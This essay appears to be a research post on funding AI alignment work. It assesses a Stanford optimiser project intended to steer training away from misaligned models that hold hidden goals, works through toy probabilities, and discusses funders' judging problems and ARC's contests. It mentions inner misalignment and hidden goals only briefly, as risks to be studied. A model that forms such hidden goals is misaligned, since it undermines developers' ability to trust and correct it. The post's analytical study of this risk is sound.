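Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received an Alignment Project grant to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. According to UK AISI, nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. The long-term goal is to steer training towards safer models.

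If everything worked, developers could calculate how likely training was to produce a dangerous model and change the procedure before starting. That would be a large benefit, because it would address inner misalignment before it arises. This approach isn't clearly necessary, since developers might instead detect dangerous models after training or limit what those models can do.

The benefit depends on several further conditions. The optimiser has to work on large language models at an acceptable cost, and developers have to use it in every stage of training that could create a hidden goal. They also have to connect a distribution over weights to the behaviour of the resulting models. If p(θ) is the probability density of ending training with weights θ, and A is the set of weights that give an aligned model, then

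P(aligned) = ∫_A p(θ) dθ.

The optimiser's theory would supply p but not identify which weights belong to A. Identifying them could require something like a solution to ELK.

The researchers hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simple, misaligned ones. This would help only if complexity is a good enough guide to alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces a simple misaligned model 90% of the time, a complex misaligned model 9% of the time and a complex aligned model 1% of the time. If developers made every complex solution 1,000 times as likely relative to the simple ones, the chance of an aligned model would be

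(1,000 × 1) / (90 + 1,000 × 9 + 1,000 × 1) ≈ 0.10.

The change would raise the chance of an aligned model from about 1% to about 10%, so the model would still be misaligned nine times out of ten. If no complex misaligned solutions existed, the same change would raise the chance to more than 90%. The project's value therefore depends heavily on what other complex solutions exist, which a theory of the optimiser alone may not reveal.

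Early signs of failure are easier to specify. The optimiser might converge too slowly at scale, or its results might not follow the predicted distribution. Researchers could also train small networks on a task with two known solutions and see whether they can choose which one the networks learn. Failure there would be a strong reason to stop expecting control over larger models. The project plans to examine whether predictability leads to practical control, which is one of its main bridging assumptions. This is a good reason to fund it, and a better one than the elegance of the theory. Even after success on small networks, researchers would still need a way to recognise the aligned solutions in a large one.

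### Judges, outcomes and applicants who learn the test

Funders also need the expertise to judge applicants' answers. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals in three of its 21 areas, and said it might lack the expertise to recognise useful ones in all three. Two of these areas were conceptual research and new agendas for superintelligence, where the argument for relevance matters most because no standard experiment can replace it. If John Wentworth is right that the field neglects its hardest problems, this policy makes the neglect worse. For new agendas, Open Philanthropy was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months, which would let applicants develop their ideas with advisers and give the funder more to judge.

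Lack of time makes these judgments harder. Before it knew that it would receive more than 800 applications, UK AISI had planned to announce its first-stage decisions one week after the deadline. Judges at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to make many fuzzy decisions in its ELK contest, even though the problem was precise. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and said it did not have time to correct its mistakes.

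Funders also learn little from outcomes. Open Philanthropy's six-monthly reports could show whether a project had achieved the result promised in (b), but not whether the explanation in (c) was right. UK AISI similarly reviews each final report to see whether researchers delivered the agreed outcomes. Whether those outcomes reduce risk may depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet. Funders could at least record whether developers adopted a method, or whether other researchers found one of its bridging assumptions false.

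Applicants may also learn to give the answers that funders want. The Alignment Project's sponsors helped finalists to improve their theories of change, which may have improved the research but also made weak projects harder to recognise. Suppose that a third of proposals would reduce risk if they succeeded, and that before any coaching, 80% of these and 20% of the others have a convincing theory of change. A proposal with a convincing theory of change then has a 67% chance of being one that would reduce risk if it succeeded. If coaching raises the two figures to 95% and 70% without changing the projects, that chance falls to 40%. Coaching does more good when it leads applicants to change their plans. A separate panel prevents sponsors from judging their own work, but the panel still sees the improved proposals.

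The same thing can happen when a score replaces the judges. In the first phase of ARC's contest on random networks, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, while ARC hoped for mechanistic ones. AIcrowd reports that the organisers changed the second phase to networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make methods like ARC's more competitive. They also banned calculations that their counting tool could not measure. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by a participant, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The participant attributes this to prizes for scores, which reward entrants for not explaining their methods, unlike prizes for contributions, which reward publishing.

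ARC could adjust its contest because it saw within months, from the winning methods, that the score wasn't selecting for what it wanted. A funder that relies on theories of change may wait years for similar feedback. It could get feedback sooner by paying critics to challenge the assumptions that connect its already funded projects to reduced risk, as ARC did when it offered to pay for reasons to give up.
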